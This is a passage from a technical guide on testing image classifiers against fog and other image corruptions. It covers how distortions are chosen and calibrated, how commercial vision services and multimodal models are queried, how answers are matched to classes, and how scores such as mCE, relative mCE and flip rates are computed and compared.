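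| Severity 3 | PSNR (lower = stronger) | 1 − SSIM (higher = stronger) | LPIPS (higher = stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.3 dB | 0.193 | 0.311 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 dB | 0.027 | 0.513 |

PSNR is based on the average squared difference between pixels. The values in the table correspond to a typical change of about 0.24 per pixel for fog and 0.16 for noise, on the 0-to-1 scale. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and LPIPS compares how a trained neural network represents the two images. Fog is the stronger distortion by PSNR and SSIM, but noise is stronger by LPIPS. At severity 5, noise is also stronger by PSNR.

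As Becker and colleagues say, none of these measures can substitute for a measure of difficulty. Brightening at severity 3 has a PSNR of 12.9 dB, close to that of fog, yet Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that fog often obscures an object's class more than brightness does. The measures are more useful for finding uneven steps between severity levels. Fog's PSNR barely changes between severities 3 and 4, which use the same fog strength, and frost becomes milder from 3 to 4 by two of the three measures.

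Severity levels are more meaningful when the evaluator ties them to physical quantities. Optical fog can be set by visibility in metres, noise by the amount of light reaching the sensor, and motion blur by the distance an object moves during the exposure. A buyer can then compare each level with records of local conditions. Physical units still don't make different distortions comparable, since no light level is naturally equivalent to 100 metres of visibility.

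An evaluator can use human accuracy to compare distortions by finding the strength of each at which people's accuracy falls to, say, 90%, and using that as a common level. Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy declines slowly at first and then drops quickly past a turning point, which differs between dissimilar distortions. Finding the 90% level therefore requires people's answers at many strengths. The four kinds of noise gave nearly the same curve, so answers for one can serve for all four, but an evaluator using fog would have to collect new ones.

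Measuring image similarity takes fewer resources. Shen and colleagues measured each picture's visual change on a scale from 0, for an unaltered image, to 1, for one with no visual information left. They drew distortion strengths at random, plotted accuracy against visual change and used the curve's average height as the score. Measuring visual change also corrects for how differently one setting can affect different pictures. For example, the same brightening can reveal an object in a dark photograph but wash out a pale photograph.

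Their measurements also show that five fixed settings can miss much of the scale. They divided the scale into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise covered 44% of the scale, with almost nothing in the milder half, and its motion blur covered 33%. These gaps can change which model looks better. Of two related networks trained on artistically restyled photographs, one did better on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise and the other over the full range. This is a reason to include several mild levels in a fog test, and mild fog may also be the most common in practice.

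### Letting a language model choose

An evaluator can also choose distortions to suit a particular use. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepBench, a program that uses a language model to choose them. The prompt describes the setting and lists 16 available distortions with a short explanation of each. GPT-4o then picks the relevant ones and explains why. Koddenbrock and colleagues repeated this ten times for each of six settings, including driving, satellite images and medical scans, and kept the distortions that GPT-4o picked in a majority of the runs.

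DeepBench can then test a classifier without labels, much as Dooley and colleagues tested face detectors. For an image *x* with *K* distorted copies, the share of changed answers, or flip probability, is

$$\mathrm{FP}(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(c(x,\theta_k))\neq f(x)\big],$$

where θ*ₖ* is the setting of the distortion *c* for copy *k*, and the bracket equals 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 20 copies get a different answer, the flip probability is 0.15.

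GPT-4o's choices of distortion followed every rule on Koddenbrock and colleagues' own list of obvious inclusions and exclusions. It chose brightness and contrast in almost every setting and artificial clouds for satellite images, and never chose rain for medical scans. The researchers then tested CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, three models that classify a picture by matching it to written class names. CLIP had the lowest error on distorted images in all six settings, while ALIGN's accuracy on faces fell almost to chance under slight noise.

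Their test images had labels, so they could also check the label-free measure. For each model, flips rose as accuracy fell, with correlations between −0.79 and −1.00. Comparing models was less reliable, as the driving results show:

| Model | Clean accuracy (averaged over classes) | Error on distorted images, relative to CLIP | Flips, relative to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
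| ALIGN | 86% | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP | 80% | 1.09 | 0.88 |

CLIP ranks best by error and worst by flips, and SigLIP's rankings are the reverse. One likely reason is that a change from a wrong answer to the right one counts as a flip, and CLIP had the most wrong answers that could change in this way. The label-free test, which counts flips, is therefore better for finding which distortions most affect one classifier than for choosing between classifiers.

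The selection method also has weaknesses. GPT-4o could choose only from the list it received, which doesn't include fog, so even a better language model couldn't have chosen fog for driving. The researchers also ran the prompt at temperature 0, which makes a language model's output nearly repeatable, so agreement between ten runs is little evidence that a reworded description would produce the same choices. They checked which distortions GPT-4o chose, but not whether the strengths were realistic.

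The prompt is a request for advice on data augmentation, which means altering training images so that a model learns to tolerate the alterations. Predicting which distortions a camera will encounter is a different task. GPT-4o recommended mirrored faces because they would make a dataset more diverse, which is a reason to train on them. Such a list could save time as a first draft, but someone who knows the site should revise it.

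### A list for a roadside camera

Consider a camera on a mast beside a main road. A program cuts out each passing vehicle, at distances of 30 to 80 metres, and a classifier labels it as a car, van, lorry, bus or motorcycle. The evaluator has labelled pictures from clear days and knows the distances, so optical fog is practical. The optical formula gives the contrast that remains:

| Visibility | Contrast left at 30 m | Contrast left at 80 m |
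|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 80% | 55% |
| 200 m | 64% | 30% |
| 100 m | 41% | 9% |
| 50 m | 17% | under 1% |

At 50 metres of visibility, the farthest vehicles are effectively invisible. The evaluator should score the classifier at this level only on vehicles that people can still identify, and report separately how many the fog hid.

Becker and colleagues sort distortions by whether they arise in the environment, the lens and sensor, image processing and compression, or transmission. For the rest of the list, going through these stages in order, from the road to the classifier, makes it harder to overlook something.

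| Distortion | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optical fog | Include, four levels | It is the main question, and visibility records show how common each level is |
| Brightness | Include, darker and brighter | The camera works at dusk and in low sun |
| Rain | Include | It is common at the site and reduces visibility in its own way |
| Snow, frost | Depends on the site | A mild climate rules out both, and a heated housing prevents frost |
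| Spatter | Include | Fog and traffic leave drops and dirt on the lens |
| Motion blur | Include | A vehicle crossing the view at 90 km/h moves 5 cm in 1/500 of a second and 50 cm in 1/50 |
| Shot noise | Include, alone and with fog | Fog often comes at dawn, when the sensor has little light |
| JPEG compression | Include, at the camera's own settings | The camera compresses every picture before sending it |
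| ImageNet-C fog | Include severity 3, outside the main score | It allows a rough comparison with published results |
| Contrast | Omit from the score | It nearly duplicates fog, though it can help to explain a fog failure |
| Gaussian noise | Omit | Shot noise already covers low light |
| Impulse noise | Omit | It imitates bit errors, which belong in a test of the data link |
| Defocus blur | Omit | The lens has a fixed focus, and a slipped lens is a maintenance fault |
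| Zoom and frosted-glass blur | Omit | The camera stays still and has clear glass |
| Elastic stretching | Omit | Nothing in this system bends the picture |
| Pixelation | Omit | Enlarging distant vehicles already pixelates the clean pictures |
| Mirroring, rotation | Omit | The mast is fixed |

When distortions occur together, the program should apply them in the order they arise: fog, motion blur, drops on the lens, noise and then compression. Compressing the picture before adding the noise would leave the noise unnaturally crisp. The evaluator should repeat the human check on the combinations, because fog and noise that are each mild enough alone can together hide a motorcycle.

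## Running the test on a model that can only be queried

An evaluator who has settled the distortions and their strengths still has to make the files, send them and score the answers. Mistakes at this stage rarely cause an error message. More often they shift an accuracy figure by a few points, and the result looks normal. For 1,000 photographs and the full ImageNet-C list, the procedure is:

```
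photos    = 1,000 labelled images, resized and saved as PNG
reference = 100 of these photos

for photo in photos:
    store the answer to send(photo)              # clean answers
send each reference photo four more times        # do the answers repeat?

for photo in photos:
    for distortion in the 15 distortions:
        seed = new random number; save it
        for severity in 1 to 5:
            save distort(photo, distortion, severity, seed)

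for file in the saved distorted files, in random order:
    store the answer to send(file)
    after every 5,000 files: send the reference photos again

for answer in the stored answers:
    label   = match(answer, list of classes)
    correct = (label is the photo's true label)
```

The distorted files need 1,000 × 15 × 5 = 75,000 queries, the clean ones another 1,000, and the repeats 1,900. At one query per second, the whole run takes about 22 hours, and at an assumed price of $1.50 per thousand queries it costs about $117. A test of fog alone, at five severities, needs 6,000 queries plus repeats.

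The evaluator runs the clean photographs first because this costs little and exposes many faults. If a classifier with a published accuracy of 80% gets only 55% of them right, the fault is probably in the files or the label matching, and the evaluator can fix it before paying for the other 75,000 queries.

### Preparing the files

The evaluator should resize images before distorting them. Suppose noise changes each pixel of an 896-pixel image by a typical 40 grey levels out of 255, and the service then shrinks the image to 224 pixels. Each new pixel averages 16 old ones, so the typical change falls to 10 levels. Fine blur also loses most of its effect, while smooth fog remains almost unchanged. The classifier will seem to handle noise and blur well and fog comparatively badly, only because the images were distorted before they were resized. To find out whether a service shrinks its inputs,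 an evaluator can send the same photographs at both sizes with equally strong noise. If noise reduces accuracy much less at the larger size, shrinking is the likely reason.

The evaluator can catch many other faults by running the clean photographs through the whole distortion program at zero strength and checking that the output matches the originals pixel for pixel. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, a guide to a test script for object detectors, numbers clean data as severity 0. The check can reveal swapped colours, which occur because some image libraries store red, green and blue in the opposite order from others. This fault is easy to miss from accuracy alone, because a classifier may still recognise a pedestrian with a blue face, so accuracy falls by a believable amount instead of collapsing.

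Losing a photograph's orientation can also skew the results. Phones often store a photograph sideways, with a tag in the file that software uses to turn it upright. If a distortion program drops the tag, the foggy picture comes out sideways, and the evaluator blames the fog for the wrong answer. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that Google's labels changed when the same image was rotated, so the error would be serious on at least one commercial service.

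JPEG compression after the distortion can lower accuracy by several points, as the two versions of ImageNet-C showed. If the service accepts only JPEG, the evaluator should save the clean photographs at the same quality setting, so that compression affects both sets of images equally. PNG avoids this loss, but noise compresses badly, so a noisy PNG can be much larger than the clean one and exceed a service's upload limit. If the scoring program counts rejected uploads as wrong answers, the results will include errors on images the classifier never received.

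Severity numbers can also be off by one. YAMLE, the library whose fog constants appear above, names its distortions "fog_0" to "fog_4" but passes severities 1 to 5 to the underlying functions, so an evaluator who asks for "fog_1" gets severity 2. The evaluator can detect the shift by measuring the contrast of a few output files, because severity 1 should leave about 40% of the original contrast in a photograph that contains pure white.

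The pseudocode draws one seed per photograph and distortion and reuses it at all five severities. This keeps the fog pattern nearly the same each time, so a change in the classifier's answer is more likely to come from the fog's strength. Saving the seeds lets someone else regenerate the images, but only with the same version of the software, so the evaluator should keep the image files too. At 224 pixels square, all 75,000 images take up at most about 11 gigabytes.

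### When the service changes the picture or the model

A service may remove noise, stretch contrast or crop the edges of a picture before passing it to the classifier. If heavy noise barely reduces accuracy but mild blur reduces it a lot, a hidden noise filter is one possible explanation, though a classifier trained on noisy images would produce the same pattern. Which explanation is right doesn't matter to someone buying the service, since any filter is included, but it does matter to someone who plans to run the same model inside a camera, where the filter may be missing.

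Providers also replace their models without telling users. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) repeatedly sent the same photographs to the services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in two periods spanning 11 months. One of the three, which they did not name, changed its top label for 16.19% of the photographs in a set of 1,650 and for 5.85% in a set of 5,000. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) describes sending images to one service every eight days from November 2018 to March 2019 and finding 331 changed responses. In 191 of these, the top label shifted in emphasis rather than becoming more specific or more general.

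A model update during a test can distort the measured accuracy gap. If the classifier with 80% clean accuracy and 57% in fog gains four points on both from an update between the clean run and the fog run, the evaluator records 80% and 61%. The recorded gap is 19 points, although the actual gap was 23 points both before and after the update.

The reference photographs are meant to detect model updates. Cummaudo and colleagues recommend that developers keep a representative set of images and check it frequently against their chosen service. The set has to be large enough to detect small changes. If an update changes 5% of answers, there is a 36% chance that 20 reference photographs will show no change, but the chance is under 1% with 100. When the reference answers change, the evaluator should resend all the clean photographs and any distorted ones sent before the change. Some providers let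 users request a dated version of a model, which is simpler.

A model's output can change without an update. Cummaudo and colleagues often found that a top label's confidence had changed by less than a millionth, which they attributed to statistical noise. Labels can vary too. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) sent the same 625 photographs to GPT-4o 31 times with the temperature set to 0. Accuracy still varied slightly around an average of 74.7%, while three openly available models gave identical answers every time.

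This is why the pseudocode sends each reference photograph five times at the start. If 3% of answers differ between two identical requests, a mild fog that changes 4% of answers has little visible effect. Random changes affect accuracy less than they affect a count of changed answers, because some turn right answers wrong and others do the reverse.

### Matching answers to classes

A research classifier trained on ImageNet returns one of the 1,000 class names, so scoring takes one line of code, but a commercial service uses its own vocabulary. Cummaudo and colleagues give the example of a border collie, which a service might label "border collie", "collie" or "animal". The three services in their study shared a top label on fewer than 5% of the photographs in each set. A low score on undistorted images may therefore mean that the service uses different words from the test set. One sign of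 this is a class in which every answer for an undistorted image is marked wrong.

The usual remedy is a list of accepted names for each class. The evaluator can draft it from the answers for clean images but should finish it before looking at any answers for foggy ones, because it's tempting to judge answers more generously when the fog is thick. Fog may also make answers vaguer. If "border collie" becomes "dog", the classifier has identified the animal but not the breed, so it's fairest to report accuracy at both levels. The program should ignore capitalisation, because two of the three services changed theirs during Cummaudo and colleagues' study.

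The test also needs a rule for handling tied scores. One service gave the same highest score to several labels on 57% to 82% of photographs, depending on the image set. For a picture of hot chocolate, seven labels tied, including "cup", "dessert" and "hot chocolate". If a program takes the first label in the list, its choice among tied labels depends on whatever order the service used.

The test labels contain errors. ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", whose pictures show the same thing, so Kisel and colleagues accept either name for both. They also had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes. In 9.6% of the photographs, the original label was not among the correct ones, and another 4.3% showed nothing on the list of 1,000 classes. When the recorded label is wrong, a classifier that recognises the object is marked wrong on the clean photograph.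 If fog changes its answer to the recorded label, the fog appears to have helped.

### Models that answer in words

A multimodal model, meaning a language model that also accepts pictures, can act as a classifier if the prompt lists the classes and asks for one of them. It may still answer with something else. Kisel and colleagues put all 1,000 ImageNet class names in the prompt and counted the answers that were not on the list:

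| Model | Answers outside the list |
|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% |

They recovered some of these answers with a text encoder, which turns each phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each stray answer then counts as the class name whose numbers are closest. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7%. The photographs and the model's answers were the same, so the change in scoring rule alone added nine points, slightly more than Inception v3 lost between fog severities 3 and 5 in the uncompressed test. But only 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's stray answers, and 34% of GPT-4o's, ended up in a correct class.

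Fog could make stray answers more common by hiding the object in the photograph. In Kisel and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gave stray answers for 16.4% of the photographs that showed nothing on the list, compared with 5.3% overall. An evaluator should therefore report the share of stray answers at each severity. If that share rises from 5% to 20%, much of the apparent loss of accuracy may be a failure to follow the format.

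Some of GPT-4o's stray answers amounted to "I don't know". For a harbour operator, that is a much better response to a fogged lighthouse than "water tower", but both count as wrong in ordinary accuracy. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) removes the option by including "If uncertain, guess the most likely class." in the prompt. This makes the model more comparable with an ordinary classifier, which always outputs a class. An evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves in use should permit "cannot tell" and count it separately.

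Refusals and technical errors also need their own categories. Resending a request that timed out is harmless, but resending one because the model refused or gave a strange answer gives the model an extra attempt, probably more often on foggy images than on clean ones. The 2025 experiment allowed one answer per image and no retries.

Putting several pictures in one request is cheaper but can seriously distort the results. Image collections are often sorted into one folder per class, so a script that works through the folders in order puts ten teapots in one request. When Kisel and colleagues sent ten photographs of the same class in each request, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to give the entire group one label. Grouping can also reduce accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 42.6% with one picture per request to 27.2% with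 ten. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) tested several commercial models on ImageNet-C through their public interfaces and found that o4-mini was also sensitive to the number of pictures. In a fog test, a clear photograph and its foggy copy could end up in the same request, and the model could copy the answer from one to the other. Sending one picture per request avoids these problems.

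The form of the question also affects accuracy. GPT-4o scored 99.6% when Kisel and colleagues offered it the right class and three random wrong ones, but 74.7% on the same photographs with the full list of classes. A test with four options could miss a considerable loss of detail, because a grey smudge that might be a ship is still enough to rule out "teapot". Asking for a class number instead of a name nearly eliminates stray answers but lowers accuracy, which fell from 42.6% to 7.7% for LLaVA-OneVision.

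Ramachandran and colleagues also sent blank images to see which labels a model returns when an image contains no information. This control is especially useful for fog, since very thick fog makes a photograph nearly blank. Cummaudo and colleagues sent one service a single white pixel and got back labels including "microwave oven" and "sky", with confidences of 51% to 95%. If the label a classifier returns by default is a common class in the test set, some of its correct answers in the thickest fog will be correct by chance. An evaluator can estimate how many by counting the photographs in that class.

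### AI Verify's toolbox

AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* documents a plugin that automates much of this procedure in AI Verify, an open-source testing kit from Singapore. The user supplies the test images, a table with each file's name and correct label, and the name of the column that holds the file names. The plugin then creates five severities of each distortion and calculates the model's accuracy on all of them.

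| Group | Distortions |
|---|---|
| General | Gaussian, Poisson, and salt-and-pepper noise |
| Blur | Defocus, Gaussian, glass, horizontal motion, vertical motion, zoom |
| Digital | Brightness up and down, contrast up and down, compression, random tilt, saturation |
| Environmental | Rain, fog, snow |

That makes 19 distortions and 95 test conditions, or 95,000 distorted images for a test set of 1,000. For each distortion, the output includes sample images and lists the accuracy from no distortion up to the highest severity. The toolbox plots the accuracies as line charts, one for each group. By looking at the samples, an evaluator can notice that severity 5 has erased the object or that the colours are wrong.

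The toolbox's documented output contains accuracies but not individual predictions, so the evaluator can't tell whether fog made 230 correct answers wrong, or made 260 wrong and corrected 30 others. The evaluator also can't rescore the answers after finding an error in the labels. The user can set a seed, 10 by default, but it selects which images to display, and the documentation doesn't mention one for the distortions. A distortion may not match the one with the same name in ImageNet-C. The toolbox's list differs from the original 15, and the documentation doesn't specify whether fog at severity 3 has the same strength in both.

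### Searching for the mildest failure

All of the steps so far test distortions at strengths fixed in advance. An evaluator can also start from one photograph and look for the weakest distortion that changes the answer. If *c*ₛ(*x*) is the photograph *x* with fog of strength *s*, the search looks for

$$s^*(x)=\min\{\,s : f(c_s(x))\neq f(x)\,\}.$$

Repeatedly halving the range of fog strengths finds the threshold where the classifier's answer changes faster than raising the strength in small steps. The evaluator tries the middle of the range, then the middle of the lower half if the answer changed or of the upper half if it didn't, and so on. Six queries narrow the threshold to 1/64 of the range, so 1,000 photographs take about 6,000 queries, roughly as many as a fog test at five fixed severities. Halving assumes that an answer, once changed, stays changed in thicker fog. This isn't always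 true, so the evaluator should also test some photographs in small steps across the whole range to see how often the original answer returns.

Hosseini and colleagues searched step by step in their 2017 test of Google's Cloud Vision service, raising the noise five percentage points at a time. For ordinary photographs, the first level that caused a failure averaged 14.25%, so the true thresholds were perhaps two or three points lower on average. For 40 photographs of faces, they counted a failure when the service no longer detected the face, which took 23.8% noise on average. In one image of printed text, the service read the words correctly at first but found none at 35% noise. Gaussian noise gave similar results.

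The paper states that people would still recognise the noisy pictures, and its printed examples support this, but it describes no test with human viewers. It also uses the service's own labels for the clean pictures as the standard, regardless of their quality. The top label for one clean photograph was "Property", and a change to "Ecosystem" is hard to count as a loss of accuracy. By 2019, the paper on rotated images described Google's service as having become more robust to altered inputs.

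In *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations* (2019), Ozdag, Raj and colleagues applied a search to fog, testing Inception on street scenes from Cityscapes. For each scene, they recorded Inception's answer to the clear picture from the left-hand camera. They then estimated distances by comparing the left and right pictures with a standard program, because they found the depth maps supplied with Cityscapes too imprecise for smooth fog. They added optical fog with two adjustable settings, thickness and the brightness of the airlight. The failures they report use four thicknesses, from 0.07 to 0.15 on the paper's own scale, and three brightness levels, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

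From the foggy versions that changed Inception's answer, they kept the one most similar to the clear picture, as measured by PSNR. A PSNR value converts into a typical pixel error, on the scale of 0 to 255, as follows:

$$\text{typical error} = \frac{255}{10^{\,\mathrm{PSNR}/20}}.$$

| Inception's answer to the clear picture | Failures listed | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 | 8.59 to 21.35 dB | 95 to 22 grey levels |
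| Traffic light | 22 | 9.42 to 19.69 dB | 86 to 26 |
| Bike | 20 | 8.60 to 20.76 dB | 95 to 23 |

The wrong answers include "fountain", "submarine" and "scuba diver", which shows that fog alone can produce absurd labels. But the tables list only failures. The paper doesn't report how many scenes Ozdag and colleagues tried, or how many kept the same label from Inception in every fog. The 62 failures could come from 62 scenes or several hundred, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

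The fog was not especially mild either. In 38 of the 62 cases, the PSNR was below 12.3 dB, the figure for ImageNet-C's fog at severity 3, so the pixels had changed more. PSNR is also an odd measure of mildness for fog, because it depends on how closely the airlight matches the brightness of the street. Among the paper's examples, fog with thickness 0.15 and brightness 0.6 has a PSNR of 9.44 dB, so it counts as milder than the thinner fog with thickness 0.12 and brightness 0.8, which has a PSNR of 6.74 dB. The smallest thickness that causes a failure at a realistic brightness would be more useful to a driver.

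The standard of correctness is also weak. Ozdag and colleagues counted any departure from Inception's own clear-weather answer as a potential safety error, without checking either answer against a true label. A street scene contains many objects, and Inception has to name one. "Traffic light" became "minivan" in one case and "tow truck" in another. If there was a van near the camera and the traffic light was farther away, fog could have hidden the light but not the van, and the new answer would be right. The paper asserts that people would classify the foggy pictures correctly, which isn't safe to assume at an error of 95 grey levels, and like the Cloud Vision paper, it describes no test of this.

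More elaborate searches choose where to put the distortion as well as how much to add. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that divides a picture into square patches and measures how a little distortion in each patch changes the probability of the correct class. A trained agent then adds distortion where it lowers that probability most and removes it where it has little effect, until the classifier misclassifies the picture or the agent runs out of steps. Users can supply their own distortions, such as blur or a change in brightness. The program doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it does need the class probabilities, so it won't work on a service that returns only the top label.

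Images that Sarkar and colleagues created against one classifier often fooled others too. An evaluator could therefore run the demanding search on a public model and send only the finished images to the service. The program skips any picture that the classifier under attack already gets wrong. When Sarkar and colleagues compared their images with an existing benchmark, they used the same subset of pictures for both, because otherwise one set could have had easier photographs. The method suits noise or dirt on a lens better than fog, which doesn't concentrate on the few patches where a classifier is most vulnerable.

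A search and a test at fixed strengths can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Suppose a search tries 12 fogs on each photograph, and each fog has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer. The search will find a failure for about 46% of the photographs, even though the classifier withstands 95% of the fogs. A harbour operator can use the 5% figure to estimate how often fog of this kind will cause a new error, while the 46% is the share of photographs with a weakness somewhere in the range, which is useful to a developer looking for examples to study or train on.

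A search can also yield a failure rate if the evaluator keeps the photographs that never fail. Suppose that, for four of five photographs, the classifier's answer first changes when visibility falls to 400, 250, 120 and 90 metres, and that it never changes for the fifth. At 100 metres, three of the five have failed, or 60%. If the evaluator had published only the four failures, as Ozdag and colleagues did with their 62, a reader would have calculated 75%.

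## Turning predictions into robustness scores

After a run, the evaluator knows whether the classifier labeled each clean and distorted photograph correctly. The evaluator can turn these results into a score in several common ways, which can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

### The gap and the curve

Suppose a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 clean photographs correctly, and 460 of them correctly after fog is added. The accuracy gap is 30 percentage points. *RobustFormer* (2024) also divides the gap by clean accuracy and subtracts the result from 1. Here that gives 1 − 30/76, or 0.61, so the classifier kept 61% of its clean accuracy. A classifier that fell from 40% to 10% would have the same gap but would keep only 25%.

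A gap describes only one strength of fog, so the evaluator should also plot accuracy at every strength. Inception v3's accuracy in uncompressed fog fell from 67.3% to 51.0% across the five severity levels, with an average of 59.9%. A hypothetical classifier that scored 75%, 73%, 70%, 55% and 27% would have almost the same average, but it would be the better choice for a site with only light fog and a bad choice for a site with thick fog. The plot's horizontal axis should show fog strength or visibility rather than severity level, because the levels are unevenly spaced.

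### Corruption error and mCE

ImageNet-C's main score combines the five severities and then compares the result with an older network. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier *f* gets wrong under distortion *c* at severity *s*. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption error as

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Papers usually report both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 on everything. Lower scores are better.

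Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's because some distortions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassifies 81.9% of foggy images on average, but only 56.5% of brightened ones. They add that any baseline would work, and that one with a 100% error rate would make the score a plain average. AlexNet only sets the scale, so beating it does not make a classifier good enough for any particular use.

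Multiplying by AlexNet's error turns a published score back into an error rate. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers often use as a baseline, has a fog corruption error of 66:

$$0.66\times 81.9\%=54.1\%.$$

ResNet-50's error rate on clean images is 23.9%. In ImageNet-C's fog, its accuracy falls from 76.1% to 45.9%, a drop of about 30 points. Its mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% is easy to misread as an error rate, but it is measured relative to AlexNet's errors. Multiplying each of ResNet-50's 15 corruption scores by AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption gives an average error rate of about 61%.

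The choice of divisor cannot change which classifier does better on a single distortion, as *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) notes. It can change the order in an average, because it gives the distortions different weights. One extra point of error raises the corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness and 1.2 for fog. Suppose these are the only two distortions:

| | Error in fog | Error in brightness | Plain average | Average after dividing by AlexNet |
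|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 50% | 30% | 40.0% | 57.1% |
| Classifier Y | 40% | 39% | 39.5% | 58.9% |

Y has the better plain average and X the better mCE, although Y makes far fewer mistakes in fog.

Scores called mCE are not always comparable. *From Code to Field* (2025), a test on diseased mango leaves, divides by the errors of ResNet101, the model with the lowest clean accuracy in that study. *PushPull-Net* (2024) uses the name for a plain average with no divisor. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of VGG16-BN. In that test, MnasNet has an mCE of 1.85 despite a clean accuracy above 97%. Readers cannot tell from this ratio alone how many characters MnasNet misread, because 1.85 times VGG16-BN's error can still be small.

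### Measuring decline with relative mCE

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few mistakes on any image. Relative corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

Relative mCE is the average over the 15 distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich's printed formula lacks the inner brackets, which *RECAP* (2026) includes. Without them, a reader might subtract the clean error once instead of five times and get 67 for ResNet-50 in fog. The published figure is 79, which matches the formula above. In fog, ResNet-50's error rises by 30.2 points and AlexNet's by 38.4 points (from 43.5% to 81.9%), giving a ratio of 0.79, or 79%.

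A weak classifier can do well on relative mCE because it has less accuracy to lose. When ImageNet-C stretches small regions of the image, AlexNet's error rises by 21 points and ResNet-50's by 31. ResNet-50 therefore gets a relative score of 146, much worse than AlexNet's 100, even though it makes fewer mistakes on the stretched images (55% against 65%). A program that guessed at random would lose no accuracy under any distortion and get a perfect relative mCE of zero. *RECAP* reports a less extreme case on distorted handwritten digits, where its method had the lowest relative mCE, 34.1%, but a higher error on undistorted digits.

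Relative mCE also gives more weight to mild distortions, because it divides a model's rise in error by AlexNet's. AlexNet's rise is 38.4 points for fog but 13 for brightness, so an extra point of error in brightness counts almost three times as much as one in fog. Someone interested in fog learns more from the two error rates than from this ratio.

### DenseNet-121 against ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The measures disagree about which is better:

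| | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 25.6% | 23.9% | ResNet-50 |
| mCE | 73.4 | 76.7 | DenseNet-121 |
| Relative mCE | 92.8 | 105.0 | DenseNet-121 |

ResNet-50 is more accurate on clean images, but DenseNet-121 makes fewer mistakes on distorted ones. DenseNet-121's advantage is larger in relative mCE, which is based on how much error rises from clean to distorted images, because its clean error is higher.

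The choice between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 depends on how many of a camera's pictures are distorted. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* gives plain accuracies for both networks, averaged over a longer list of distortions. DenseNet-121 scores 74.4% on clean images and 43.5% on distorted ones, and ResNet-50 scores 76.1% and 41.6%. ResNet-50 is therefore 1.7 points better on clean images and about 2 points worse on distorted ones. It would be right more often overall if fewer than about 47% of the pictures were distorted, with the same mixture of distortions as in the test. Few cameras produce that many distorted pictures, so a buyer who chose DenseNet-121 for its lower mCE would usually get slightly more errors. DenseNet-121 would still make sense if errors on distorted pictures did more harm.

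These averages don't show which network does better in fog, and an average can hide a very bad result on one distortion. SqueezeNet, a small network for devices with little memory, has an mCE of 104.4, slightly worse than AlexNet's. But its corruption error for JPEG compression is 134, which means it gets 81% of compressed images wrong. Leaving out JPEG would lower its average only to about 102, so a buyer whose camera compresses every picture could easily miss the problem. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) describes the same problem outside image classification, where a method can lower the average error but leave one severe failure in place. A report that gives an average should therefore also name the worst distortion and its error rate.

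### How often the answer changes

The 1,000 photographs in the running example fall into four groups:

| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 440 | 320 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 20 | 220 |

The flip probability is the share of photographs whose answer changed. It includes the 320 that went from right to wrong and the 20 that went from wrong to right. Some of the 220 that were wrong both times may also have changed, say from "water tower" to "submarine". If 150 did, the total is 490 flips, or 49% of the photographs, compared with an accuracy gap of 30 points.

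Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's and call the result the flip rate, so a reader should check which of the two a paper reports. They measured flips mostly on short sequences in which each picture differs slightly from the one before. For gradual brightening, AlexNet's flip probability is 4.89% and ResNet-50's flip rate is 62%, so ResNet-50 changed its answer at about 3% of the steps. Their ten types of sequence do not include fog, but an evaluator can make a fog sequence by thickening the same cloud in small steps. This would be useful for a harbour camera, because an answer that keeps changing as the fog rolls in could set off repeated alarms.

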